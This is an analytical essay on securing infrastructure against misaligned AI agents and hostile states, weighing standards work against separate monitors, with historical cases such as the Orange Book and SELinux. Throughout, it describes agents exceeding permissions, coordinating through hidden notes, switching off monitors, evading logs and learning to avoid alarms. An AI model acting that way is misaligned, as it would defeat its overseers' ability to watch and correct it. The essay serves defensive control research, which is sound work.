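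The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked all of them, but that count leaves out any attempts nobody noticed. Even on the generous assumption that the 47 were a fair sample of what an adversary would try, the true success rate could still be 6% per attempt. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that all 47 would fail, and an agent would have roughly even odds of succeeding within 11 tries.

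Most companies probably do worse than Microsoft, whose network engineers are likely to set permissions more carefully than average. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said that their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in a high figure.

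Some vendors make stronger claims. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) presents a system that requires cryptographic proof for every action, and reports that it caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms. The threat model includes an attacker who controls an application and has stolen some of its keys, but it assumes that the services storing policies and logs are trustworthy and excludes attacks on the underlying software where the checks run. Those limits are reasonable for a bank, but agents at a frontier developer may help maintain that software, so a misaligned agent could attack from inside software that the design assumes is secure.

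### Who keeps the log

Most companies keep logs to fix faults and satisfy auditors. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that the party whose conduct is in question usually writes, stores and displays the record. Such a record is fine for fixing faults but much less useful in a dispute.

A company can stop an agent from tampering with a log by storing the log where the agent can't reach it, but the company itself can still alter it. If a regulator wanted to know whether a frontier developer had ignored a warning before a serious incident, the developer could already have deleted the warning.

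Tamper-evident logging, which chains the fingerprints of successive entries, makes such changes detectable. The fingerprint of entry n is:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short number, called a fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Deleting one log entry breaks the chain of fingerprints, but someone who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate every later fingerprint so that the chain looks intact.

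Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company Aurite AI sells a system of this kind, add a digital signature to each entry, so an intruder would need the signing key as well as access to the log. They acknowledge that an operator with both could still rewrite the log. The remaining protection is a copy held by someone else. If an auditor saved fingerprint 600 on Monday and the company rewrote the earlier entries on Tuesday, the new log would have a different fingerprint 600. The auditor would know that the log had changed, but might not be able to recover the original entries.

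If the auditor takes a copy only once a week, the company could therefore alter up to a week of entries before anyone outside had seen them. A fingerprint is only a few dozen characters and reveals nothing useful about the entries, so a developer could send one to an outside body every minute at almost no cost. METR's assessment of four frontier developers relied partly on what the companies chose to tell it, and records with outside witnesses would let a future assessor check what it was told. Ordinary buyers have some use for such records too. For example, a bank may want proof that its vendor's system refused a payment.

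Even a log that no one has tampered with can be incomplete. Every entry in an export may pass its check even though the export leaves out the hour that matters. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export should state the period it covers and should count as incomplete unless the system can show that it is complete. They had to correct a mistake of their own on this point. A log also contains only what passes through the system that keeps it. A flawless record of database requests would not include messages that agents left for one another in a package service, as OpenAI's agents did.

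Commercial concerns can also leave gaps in what a system records. When an agent attempts an action that Aurite's system has no definition for, the system keeps a separate list of the names of the fields in the request but not their contents, because the contents might include private data. Someone investigating sabotage would often want those contents. Four of the system's five parts are running in private trials, and Oswal and Cadeddu give no measurements of how well these parts work.

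### What chipmakers promise

Confidential computing comes closest to a promise of protection against a powerful adversary. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, which protects virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. AMD designed it on the assumption that the cloud company's own management software is hostile. The processor encrypts memory without ever giving this software the key, detects attempts to tamper with the memory, and provides attestation.

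Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation when AI models run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines these GPUs with Intel processors. The system encrypts the links between processors and GPUs and between GPUs, and each GPU releases its keys only after the attestation checks succeed. This is meant to protect the model's weights, the user's prompts and the model's answers the whole time they are in use.

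To rely on AMD's promise, the buyer must trust AMD's factories, keys and firmware (the low-level software built into the chip), and must trust whoever owns the building not to physically attack the running machine. In a public cloud, the building's owner is usually the same company that the buyer distrusts as the operator of the management software. Trusting the company in one role but not the other can still make sense, because a hacker who takes over the software from another country has no physical access to the chips.

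Academic researchers have shown how much depends on this condition. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which attacks recent Intel and AMD processors but requires physical access. SC Media reports that the researchers obtained secret keys using cheap equipment. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia relies on the processor's protected virtual machine as its starting point.

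Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same view. According to SC Media, neither company plans a fix. AMD has responded to a different physical attack, BadRAM, by adding a check at startup, so the scope can change. Wombatech (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent, and that many organisations using the technology make false claims about what it protects.

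Systems that use these chips have the same gap, because software cannot restore a guarantee that the hardware lacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about large generative models, runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs and also leaves out physical attacks.

How much this exclusion matters depends on who has the machine. It matters most for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI, one of the problems on Chaver's shortlist. The government or company under inspection would own the data centre and have unlimited physical access to it. An inspector who received a correctly signed report could not tell whether the signing keys were still secret.

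A misaligned agent would need a person's help to tamper with the chips physically, so the exclusion matters less against it. It could still look for faults in the software. Asad and colleagues cite research in which flaws in AMD's firmware allowed forged attestations on the first generation of these chips. They also list side channels, in which someone infers secrets from timing or other traces of activity, as a risk that the design reduces but does not remove.

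Customers want protected memory to shield their programs from the machine's operator. If the program is an untrusted agent, this shielding makes the agent harder for the operator to watch. A developer would do better to put the monitor in protected memory, so that an agent with control of the surrounding system could neither read nor alter it.

The agent could still switch the monitor off, because AMD's design does not guarantee that a protected program will keep running. The developer can deal with this by making every sensitive action wait for the monitor's approval, but work then stops whenever the monitor fails. The lack of a guarantee is also useful, because the operator can always shut down a protected program that is itself the problem.

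### Measured against SL5

| Layer | What buyers mainly fear | Main weakness against a misaligned agent | Main weakness against a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Theft and fraud | The agent holds a valid credential, and its copies may share it | The state may recruit someone who issues credentials |
| Access control | Mistakes and misuse by staff | The agent can cause harm with actions that the policy allows | The state may get into the system that stores the policy |
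| Logs | Failed audits and disputes | The agent may act where nothing keeps a record | The state may control the log and its signing key |
| Confidential computing | A dishonest or hacked cloud operator | The hardware protects whatever program it runs, good or bad | The state may get physical access to the machine |

None of the four layers meets SL5 by itself, and few buyers have asked for that. The weaknesses in the last column mostly concern people and buildings. A developer could reduce them with guards, background checks and two-person approval for changes, but the foundation's engineers can't supply these measures through a standard. Controlling physical access would also make confidential computing more useful, because its protection depends on physical security that chipmakers leave to the buyer.

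SL5 is also an incomplete measure because it concerns attackers the developer is trying to keep out, and a misaligned agent is already inside. A company could withstand every foreign intelligence service and still let its agents change the training code without review. A company that would lose its weights to a competent spy might still have permissions and logs good enough to catch a clumsy agent.

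The lower standard may still help against agents like those METR assessed in early 2026, which could not keep a large rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it.

### Shlegeris on rewriting the foundations

A stronger base would be of little use if AI companies discarded it. Buck Shlegeris raises this possibility in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, which describes a period when huge numbers of AI agents do AI research inside one company. He asks whether, if the agents are secretly trying to take over, the company would also need them to rewrite the software that contains them.

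In the better case, the agents have roughly the permissions of a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They submit jobs to a scheduler, which decides where each job runs, but they can't change the scheduler. In the worse case, the agents rewrite the scheduler, the operating system, the network routers and the software that connects the GPUs. Shlegeris considers even the better case very dangerous, because agents with ordinary permissions could poison training data or start an unauthorised copy of a model. The worse case adds many more places where something could go wrong.

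One reason to expect the worse case is that computing power may become scarce relative to labour. Shlegeris uses rough figures from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading company has seven times its mid-2025 computing power and 200,000 copies of an AI coder, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies are equivalent to 6 million human programmers, perhaps 10,000 times as many as the company had before. Computing power per programmer would fall by a factor of more than 1,000.

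Companies now waste a lot of computing power to save their researchers' time. For example, they keep each person's work in a separate environment so that one person's changes don't break another's program. If agents made labour abundant while computing power was scarce, a company might put many agents on one machine and let them coordinate among themselves. It would then have much less control over which agents could exchange information.

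The company might also buy unfamiliar hardware in a hurry and need new code to run it. It might find that agents can make low-level software faster, though Shlegeris guesses that most of the gains lie in parts that don't affect security. Or it might rewrite its software because it fears that foreign governments know of flaws in the standard versions. A company rushing to reach something like SL5 could even leave its cloud provider and build replacements for software that the provider had spent years testing.

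Shlegeris is unsure how this will turn out, and there are reasons to expect less rewriting. Agents may be more patient than people with fiddly permissions, so strict access control could become easier to use. Keeping agents separate can also save computing power, because one agent's mistake doesn't ruin everyone else's work. And chipmakers have little reason to share their firmware, which limits how much low-level software an AI company could rewrite.

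A rewrite could replace a scheduler or a gateway in weeks, but it can't change chips that are already installed. Chipmakers may still drop a security feature from later models if too few customers buy it. A standard could also outlast the product that first used it. For example, work on a standard for recording which agent launched which would still be useful if the new scheduler had to follow it. Someone would have to insist on that requirement while others are trying to go faster, and someone would have to check that the agents that wrote the new code did not leave a way around it.

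The risk of a rewrite narrows the earlier gap between the standards work and the sabotage monitor. In the version where the monitor kept half its value without the feature for cutting off an agent's copies, the monitor was worth 0.30 and the standards work 0.48. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer discards the feature in a rewrite before it is needed, and that the monitor survives. The standards work would then be worth 0.29 and the monitor 0.28. The 40% is invented, but a risk of that size would remove most of the advantage of working on the base.

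### What partial improvements can do

Supporters of the commercial base can reply that it is worth improving even if it can still be broken, because a harder target takes an attacker longer to break and gives defenders more chances to notice the attempt. Suppose a misaligned agent needs to complete five steps, and ordinary controls have a 20% chance of catching it at each one. It gets through unnoticed 33% of the time. If better permissions and logs raise the chance to 30% per step, it gets through 17% of the time, about half as often.

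This works only if the agent has to take those steps. If one forgotten login lets it skip all five, improving the defenses at those steps achieves nothing, and a capable agent will look for that login. Copies can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so once one copy fails, the others may know what to avoid. The reply is therefore strongest for agents that are still fairly clumsy and for improvements that cover every route to something important.

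Weak controls can also give early warning. When a system refuses everything not specifically allowed, each refusal shows its operators what an agent tried to do. Oswal and Cadeddu treat these refusals as a way to learn which rules are missing. The 47 blocked attempts at Microsoft were useful in the same way, even though they don't prove the system would stop a serious attack. A developer that sees today's agents seeking permissions they don't need can investigate while the agents are still bad at hiding it.

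The warning may not last. Malik and colleagues report that refusals fell over the eight months as agents learned their limits. This helps Microsoft because fewer requests are wasted, but it is ambiguous evidence about misalignment, since refusals would fall whether agents had accepted their limits or learned not to set off alarms. Developers could reduce the ambiguity by keeping the early records in full and comparing them with how later agents behave when they have reason to think nobody is recording.

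## Which gets adopted: changes to the base or separate tools?

Adoption of a control matters as much as its strength, because a sabotage monitor helps only a company that runs it, and a record of refused requests helps only a company whose systems can refuse them. The US government spent decades trying both to change ordinary products and to get its own tools adopted, and its experience offers some evidence about which is easier for outsiders.

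### The Orange Book and its missing customers

From the late 1960s, US military agencies wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing each other's secrets. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the agencies tried to get them. Lipner writes as a participant, since the Orange Book credits him as a reviewer.

The agencies began by paying for secure systems, much as a foundation might pay for a monitor. In 1972 a panel of experts recommended building these systems around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that would check every access to information, protect itself, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. The panel estimated that the lack of such systems cost $100 million a year. The most ambitious project was to rebuild the Multics operating system on this principle. It never got its full funding, largely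 because some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and it had collapsed by 1976.

In the late 1970s the Department of Defense decided instead to publish security criteria, let commercial vendors build products to meet them, and evaluate the results. The criteria appeared in 1983 as the Orange Book. One of its lower classes, C2, required features such as audit records and discretionary access control, which lets users decide who may see their files. The higher classes (B1, B2, B3 and A1) also required mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that users can't waive. For example, someone without clearance can't read a secret file even if its owner wants to share it.

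Officials expected vendors to start at C2, pass quickly through B1 and then build the really secure systems, because customers would want them. Commercial customers, however, did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security system, the VAX security kernel, before putting it on sale. Lipner attributes the decision to an insufficient market. IBM built a B2 system for personal computers but gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

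The lower classes did better after a large buyer required them. A 1987 policy, promoted under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's yearly counts show 20 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Of these 76 evaluations, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above.

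The purchasing rule therefore spread features that were close to what vendors already sold, but did little to spread features customers disliked. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. Adoption also improved security less than its promoters had hoped. When people began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

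Wording caused trouble too. The specialists who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what they meant by "named objects", but the evaluators and vendors who had to apply the phrase argued over whether it covered the channels that running programs use to communicate. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries on this and many other disputes between 1985 and 2000. If the foundation's two engineers won a clause about copies of an agent, assessors could later read it in a way that did nothing against sabotage, so somebody would have to stay involved long after the standard came out.

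### How SELinux reached phones

The National Security Agency (NSA) later built SELinux to add mandatory access control to Linux, the free operating system that runs on most servers. Other developers already maintained Linux, and according to CentOS's *Appendix A. Brief Background and History of SELinux*, Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, did not want to accept SELinux alone. He suggested a framework into which different security systems could plug, and SELinux became one of its modules. The NSA also had to change how SELinux stored its security labels, because the original method required changes to every type of file system, which the Linux maintainers would not have supported. The NSA, the software company Red Hat and other developers then worked together to get the code into the main version of Linux.

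The NSA then turned to Android, which is built on Linux. Smalley and Craig, in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, explain that Android relied on Linux's discretionary controls to keep apps apart, despite their known shortcomings. Both worked at the NSA. A timeline that Smalley (2014) published shows how fast things moved once the code existed:

- On 6 January 2012, the NSA released its version for Android, and three days later Google invited the NSA to submit it.
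- Samsung began collaborating in March 2012 and shipped the first phone with it in April 2013.
- Android 4.3 included SELinux in July 2013 in "permissive" mode, which records violations without blocking them.
- Android 4.4 began blocking them on 31 October 2013, less than 22 months after the first release.

At first Android enforced the rules only on a limited set of crucial components. Android Open Source Project documentation says that full enforcement came with Android 5.0, and that developers can leave one part of the system in permissive mode while enforcing the rules everywhere else. This option made the change much easier to accept, because a mistake in the rules for a new component did not have to break the phone.

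The same technology was less widely adopted on servers. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* says SELinux is almost never used outside the military because it is so annoying to configure, and Lipner found no sign of widespread use in 2014. The difference is probably that on a phone, Google and the manufacturer write the rules once for millions of people who never see them, whereas a company running its own servers has to write and debug rules for its own programs. An outsider who gets a feature into a product may achieve little if every customer has to set it up.

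SELinux also had a purpose-built ancestor. Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, an account by someone who worked on the project, describes a system meant to exceed even the Orange Book's A1 class. The team installed only a couple of dozen, in military command centres. But type enforcement, LOCK's method of tying permissions to the program that is running, was later used in a commercial firewall and in SELinux. A separate tool that few people installed thus contributed something to the security of ordinary phones. The foundation's monitor could contribute to later products in the same way, provided that the engineers publish the design and somebody else is willing to adapt it.

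### Two proposals from policy researchers

Policy researchers have changed the base without writing any code, according to Chaver. RAND's report on protecting model weights, which set out the five security levels, became a voluntary industry standard and now appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other example is location verification, which checks where an AI chip physically is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to promote it publicly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature.

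These successes seem inexpensive, since a report costs far less than an operating system. But Chaver gives each of them only a sentence or so, and works for a funder that supports this kind of research. Nvidia's decision came after the think tank's report, but that doesn't establish that the report caused it. Governments restrict where Nvidia can sell its best chips, so the company has its own reasons to care where they end up. A developer can also name RAND's levels in a policy without reaching the higher ones.

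### What a handful of cases can show

| Case | Route | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | Separate high-security product | Digital cancelled it before sale | Lipner was a participant in this history |
| LOCK | Separate high-security product | A couple of dozen installations, and an idea that passed into SELinux | The account comes from a member of the project |
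| Orange Book, class C2 | Published criteria and a purchasing rule | Most major vendors took part | Vendors might have added the features anyway |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Published criteria | 15 completed evaluations in 15 years | Some products passed more than once |
| SELinux | Code contributed to Linux and Android | Android enforces it, but many server owners avoid it | The NSA had far more staff and influence than a foundation |
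| RAND's security levels | Published report | Three frontier developers refer to them | Referring to a level is not the same as meeting it |
| Location verification | Published proposal | Nvidia developed it | Nvidia may have had other reasons |

People remember attempts to change the base mainly when they succeed, which may be why the table seems to favour that approach. Suppose outsiders had made 40 attempts to change widely used software and four had worked. The four would be easy to find today in phones and company policies, while the other 36 would survive mostly in old mailing lists. A researcher collecting examples would see four successes out of four, although the true rate was one in ten. Lipner's counts are better evidence than the individual stories because they include unsuccessful classes, but they still leave out evaluations that vendors abandoned, such as Digital's.

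So we can't get a probability from these cases for either of the foundation's projects, and the chances in the earlier worked example remain guesses. The cases do show that outsiders can change the base, and under what conditions they have. Google asked for the NSA's code. Samsung built it into KNOX, a security product it could sell. Torvalds got a design that suited Linux. Publishing a standard was not enough to get a change adopted when it required customers to accept stricter rules for someone else's benefit.

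### Agent standards in late 2026

Agent identity has no single group of maintainers, as Linux does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers that different organisations control. The Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent sets out how they communicate with each other. Separate standards cover logins and the identity of running programs, and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help companies manage their agents' identities. Blycha and colleagues warn that any description of these tools will date quickly.

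| Body or protocol | Position in late 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Published ten tenets in October | Present standards do not fully meet the tenets, and the guide with working commercial examples is still to come |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Agent identity was a recurring theme at its 127th meeting | How to pass on a chain of delegation that another company can check |
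| OpenID Foundation | Regards agents that borrow people's logins as the most pressing threat | How to get companies to use delegation that names both the person and the agent |
| Model Context Protocol | Latest revision dated 28 July 2026 | Who bears legal responsibility for an agent's act, which Blycha and colleagues say no current protocol establishes |

Identity vendors have the most to gain from this work and the most staff to send, but others are involved too. NIST takes comments from anyone. Prominent AI safety researchers have proposed the licence-plate scheme for agents, and governments other than the US have begun to commission their own analyses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, examines how agents from different organisations might fail together. It lists agent identity standards among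 the missing pieces that its recommended controls depend on.

Standards bodies that have accepted a proposal because of misaligned AI are harder to find. NIST's tenets include revocable identities and records that an agent can't alter. AI safety researchers want both, but so do banks, which need to stop fraud and settle disputes, so the tenets aren't good evidence that arguments about misalignment persuaded NIST. The licence-plate scheme is still a proposal, as is the system that Blycha and colleagues promote, in which a registry would tie every agent to a legally responsible person. The closest thing to an acceptance is the voluntary US guidance on agents that breach their operators' limits during training.

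The foundation's engineers therefore have room to propose features, but no proof that features meant to address catastrophic risk will be adopted. They would probably do best to present each feature with an ordinary use. For example, the ability to cut off an agent together with its sub-agents also helps a company whose agent has fallen for a scam. The drawback is that the features with the best ordinary uses are also the most likely to be built without the engineers' help.

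### What buyers will ask for

Vendors already sell some controls that a charity might have considered funding. In September 2026 Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. Blycha and colleagues write that it confines each agent to a sandbox, and that separate hardware can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Their description relies on Nvidia's press release, so it doesn't show how well the product works or how many companies use it. Still, a donor who had begun funding a similar sandbox that summer would now be competing with the largest maker of AI chips.

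Buyers will probably also get a separate identity for each agent without a donor's help. They need to know which agent issued a refund and who authorised it, and vendors already offer products for this.

Buyers are less certain to adopt a separate identity for each copy of an agent. Suppose the bank runs 300 copies of a customer-service agent. If one of them refunds the wrong person, the bank wants to know which customer was involved and which instructions the agent was following. It seldom needs to know which copy did it, because they all run the same model with the same instructions. Someone investigating sabotage would need to know, since one copy may have read a note that the others never saw. Ordinary buyers might accept a compromise in which the log records a number for each copy but all 300 share one credential. Staff could then trace an action to a particular copy, but they couldn't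 revoke that copy's access without stopping the other 299.

Detailed logs have a different problem, the risk of holding them. A company could keep everything its agents read, wrote and received, so that a better monitor could search it years later. Storage could be affordable. If 1,000 agents each produced 50 megabytes of text a day, a year's records would come to about 18 terabytes, and keeping them would cost about $365 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. The risk is a larger obstacle than the storage bill because the records would contain customers' private data, thieves would want them, and a court could order the company to hand them over. A careful lawyer might well advise the company to keep what its regulators require and delete the rest.

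Companies readily buy protection from a system's operator when the operator is someone else, such as a cloud company whose machines they rent. But a frontier developer that runs its own agents is the operator, and a log it can't alter could be used as evidence against it. Few companies in that position will buy such a log unless an outsider requires it.

Courts may become one such outsider. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If the case succeeds, other developers will have a financial reason to install better controls, but they may also be tempted to keep fewer records. A rule requiring them to keep records would remove that temptation, while a lawsuit alone might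 not.

Published grades can also create some pressure to add a feature, even one that slows a product down. In 1984 IBM's security add-on for its mainframes received only a C1 rating. People at the time attributed this to its failure to guarantee that new files would contain no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed the guarantee would slow the system too much. A rival's product included it and earned the higher C2 rating at about the same time, so customers could see the difference. An equivalent grade for agent products could show buyers which ones give each copy its own credential, though it would help only if some buyers cared.

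These examples suggest that before paying anyone to build a feature, a donor should find out who would have to ask for it. Reid and colleagues set out to locate the gaps that neither markets nor voluntary standards close. In those gaps, persuading one large customer or regulator to require a feature may achieve more than building it, as the "C2 by '92" requirement did for basic controls.

### Developers that build their own controls

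The most dangerous agents may never run under the security products that ordinary companies buy. OpenAI and Anthropic already run their own monitoring, and OpenAI is designing its own security architecture. Companies like these employ excellent engineers, know their own systems, and have good reasons not to show an outside vendor what their unreleased models are doing.

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers, and this strengthens the objection. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. A frontier developer's internal agents belong to the first tier, so the developer can invent its own credentials and log format without needing another company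 to recognise them. Shared standards are most useful in the other two tiers, where companies depend on each other. An engineer who spent two years on a standard for delegation between companies might therefore do very little to help control an AI agent that is helping to train its successor.

The objection is serious, but in-house systems contain many parts the developer did not make. OpenAI's package service was third-party software. A company that writes its own monitor still usually runs it on Linux and on chips from an outside supplier. SELinux and location verification both entered at this lower level, where even the richest developers depend on others. Redwood Research thinks a company such as Google or Amazon, which has already invested heavily in fine-grained permissions, would probably have the software it needs. A newer company might not, but it could use open-source tools such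 as SELinux. So the base probably matters more for a frontier developer that has grown quickly than for one owned by an older technology giant.

Ordinary commercial products also protect the organisations that a developer's agents might attack. In the 2026 incidents, the damage happened on other people's systems. An agent that leaves its developer's network is in an open environment, where commercial products manage the credentials and permissions it encounters.

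The objection does not favour separate tools, because a developer that prefers its own software is just as unlikely to install the foundation's monitor. It does favour work that a developer's staff can copy, such as a published design, a prototype or a set of tests. Redwood Research's post said that AI companies were not then planning the kind of security measures it described, but that they might adopt them quickly and that "targeted pressure" might persuade them. Both companies have since extended their monitoring, though probably more because of a serious incident than because of any essay.

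Copying has its own drawback for a donor, who may never find out whether it happened. A vendor can report how many customers have switched on a feature, but a developer's security team may adopt part of a design without telling anyone.

### The argument for waiting

Some of this work might be much cheaper in a few years. Redwood Research argues that by the time security matters most, companies will have powerful AI systems to help with it. The usual version of this idea is that AI will find and fix flaws in software. Redwood Research is more interested in precautions that companies already know about but can't afford, because they need too much human labour. It describes four:

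- An AI reads every command that an employee tries to run, blocks the very suspicious ones, and marks the mildly suspicious ones for someone to check later.
- An AI carries out risky tasks on request, so employees no longer need permission to do them. An administrator describes the job in plain English and can't slip in a carefully crafted command.
- An AI writes detailed permissions for each program and corrects them when something breaks.
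- An AI investigates the many minor alerts that security staff never have time to follow up.

Redwood Research focuses mainly on human spies and assumes that the AI is not working against the company. It says a company could use the same methods on untrusted AI by having a trusted model monitor it. Redwood is very unsure how much these methods would reduce overall risk, but finds it plausible that they would make it far harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data.

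This might count against spending money now. Suppose a company has 500 internal programs, and an engineer needs eight hours to write and debug strict permissions for each. The job takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person. If an AI could draft the permissions and an engineer needed only ten minutes to check them for each program, the job would take about 83 hours. A foundation that had paid two engineers to make permissions easier to write would have funded an improvement that soon became worthless.

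But Redwood Research itself points out that very fine-grained permissions annoy employees and make them less productive. Suppose each of the company's 2,000 employees loses ten minutes a week because they have to ask for access or find another way to do something. The company would lose 333 hours a week, and within three months the total would exceed the 4,000 hours that the AI would have saved on writing the permissions. Somebody also has to decide that an engineer who has always had full access will now have to ask an AI, and then defend that decision when a deadline slips.

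Lipner describes a US Navy experiment that supports this worry. The Navy's secure message system, built on strict mandatory rules, was almost unusable, and people who did use it found it hard to do so securely. Better tools for writing the rules might not have helped, because the difficulty came from how people needed to share messages.

AI could reduce this friction as well. A system that understood an employee's task could grant access in seconds and withdraw it an hour later, and the ten minutes might shrink to one. It is hard to predict whether employees would accept this, and companies have little experience with anything like it. They could gain some now by starting with AI agents, where resentment over lost permissions isn't an obstacle. Staff would learn which restrictions disrupt real work before the company imposed them on employees.

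The case for waiting is good for easier configuration and faster review, which depend mostly on labour, but poor for features that a future AI would itself have to use. An AI can investigate an alert from last spring only if the company kept the records, and it can tell two agents apart only if they have different credentials. Its ability to write permissions quickly helps only if the software can enforce them. The case for waiting is especially poor when these features belong in a shared standard, because competing vendors must agree on it and powerful AI may not make them agree any faster.
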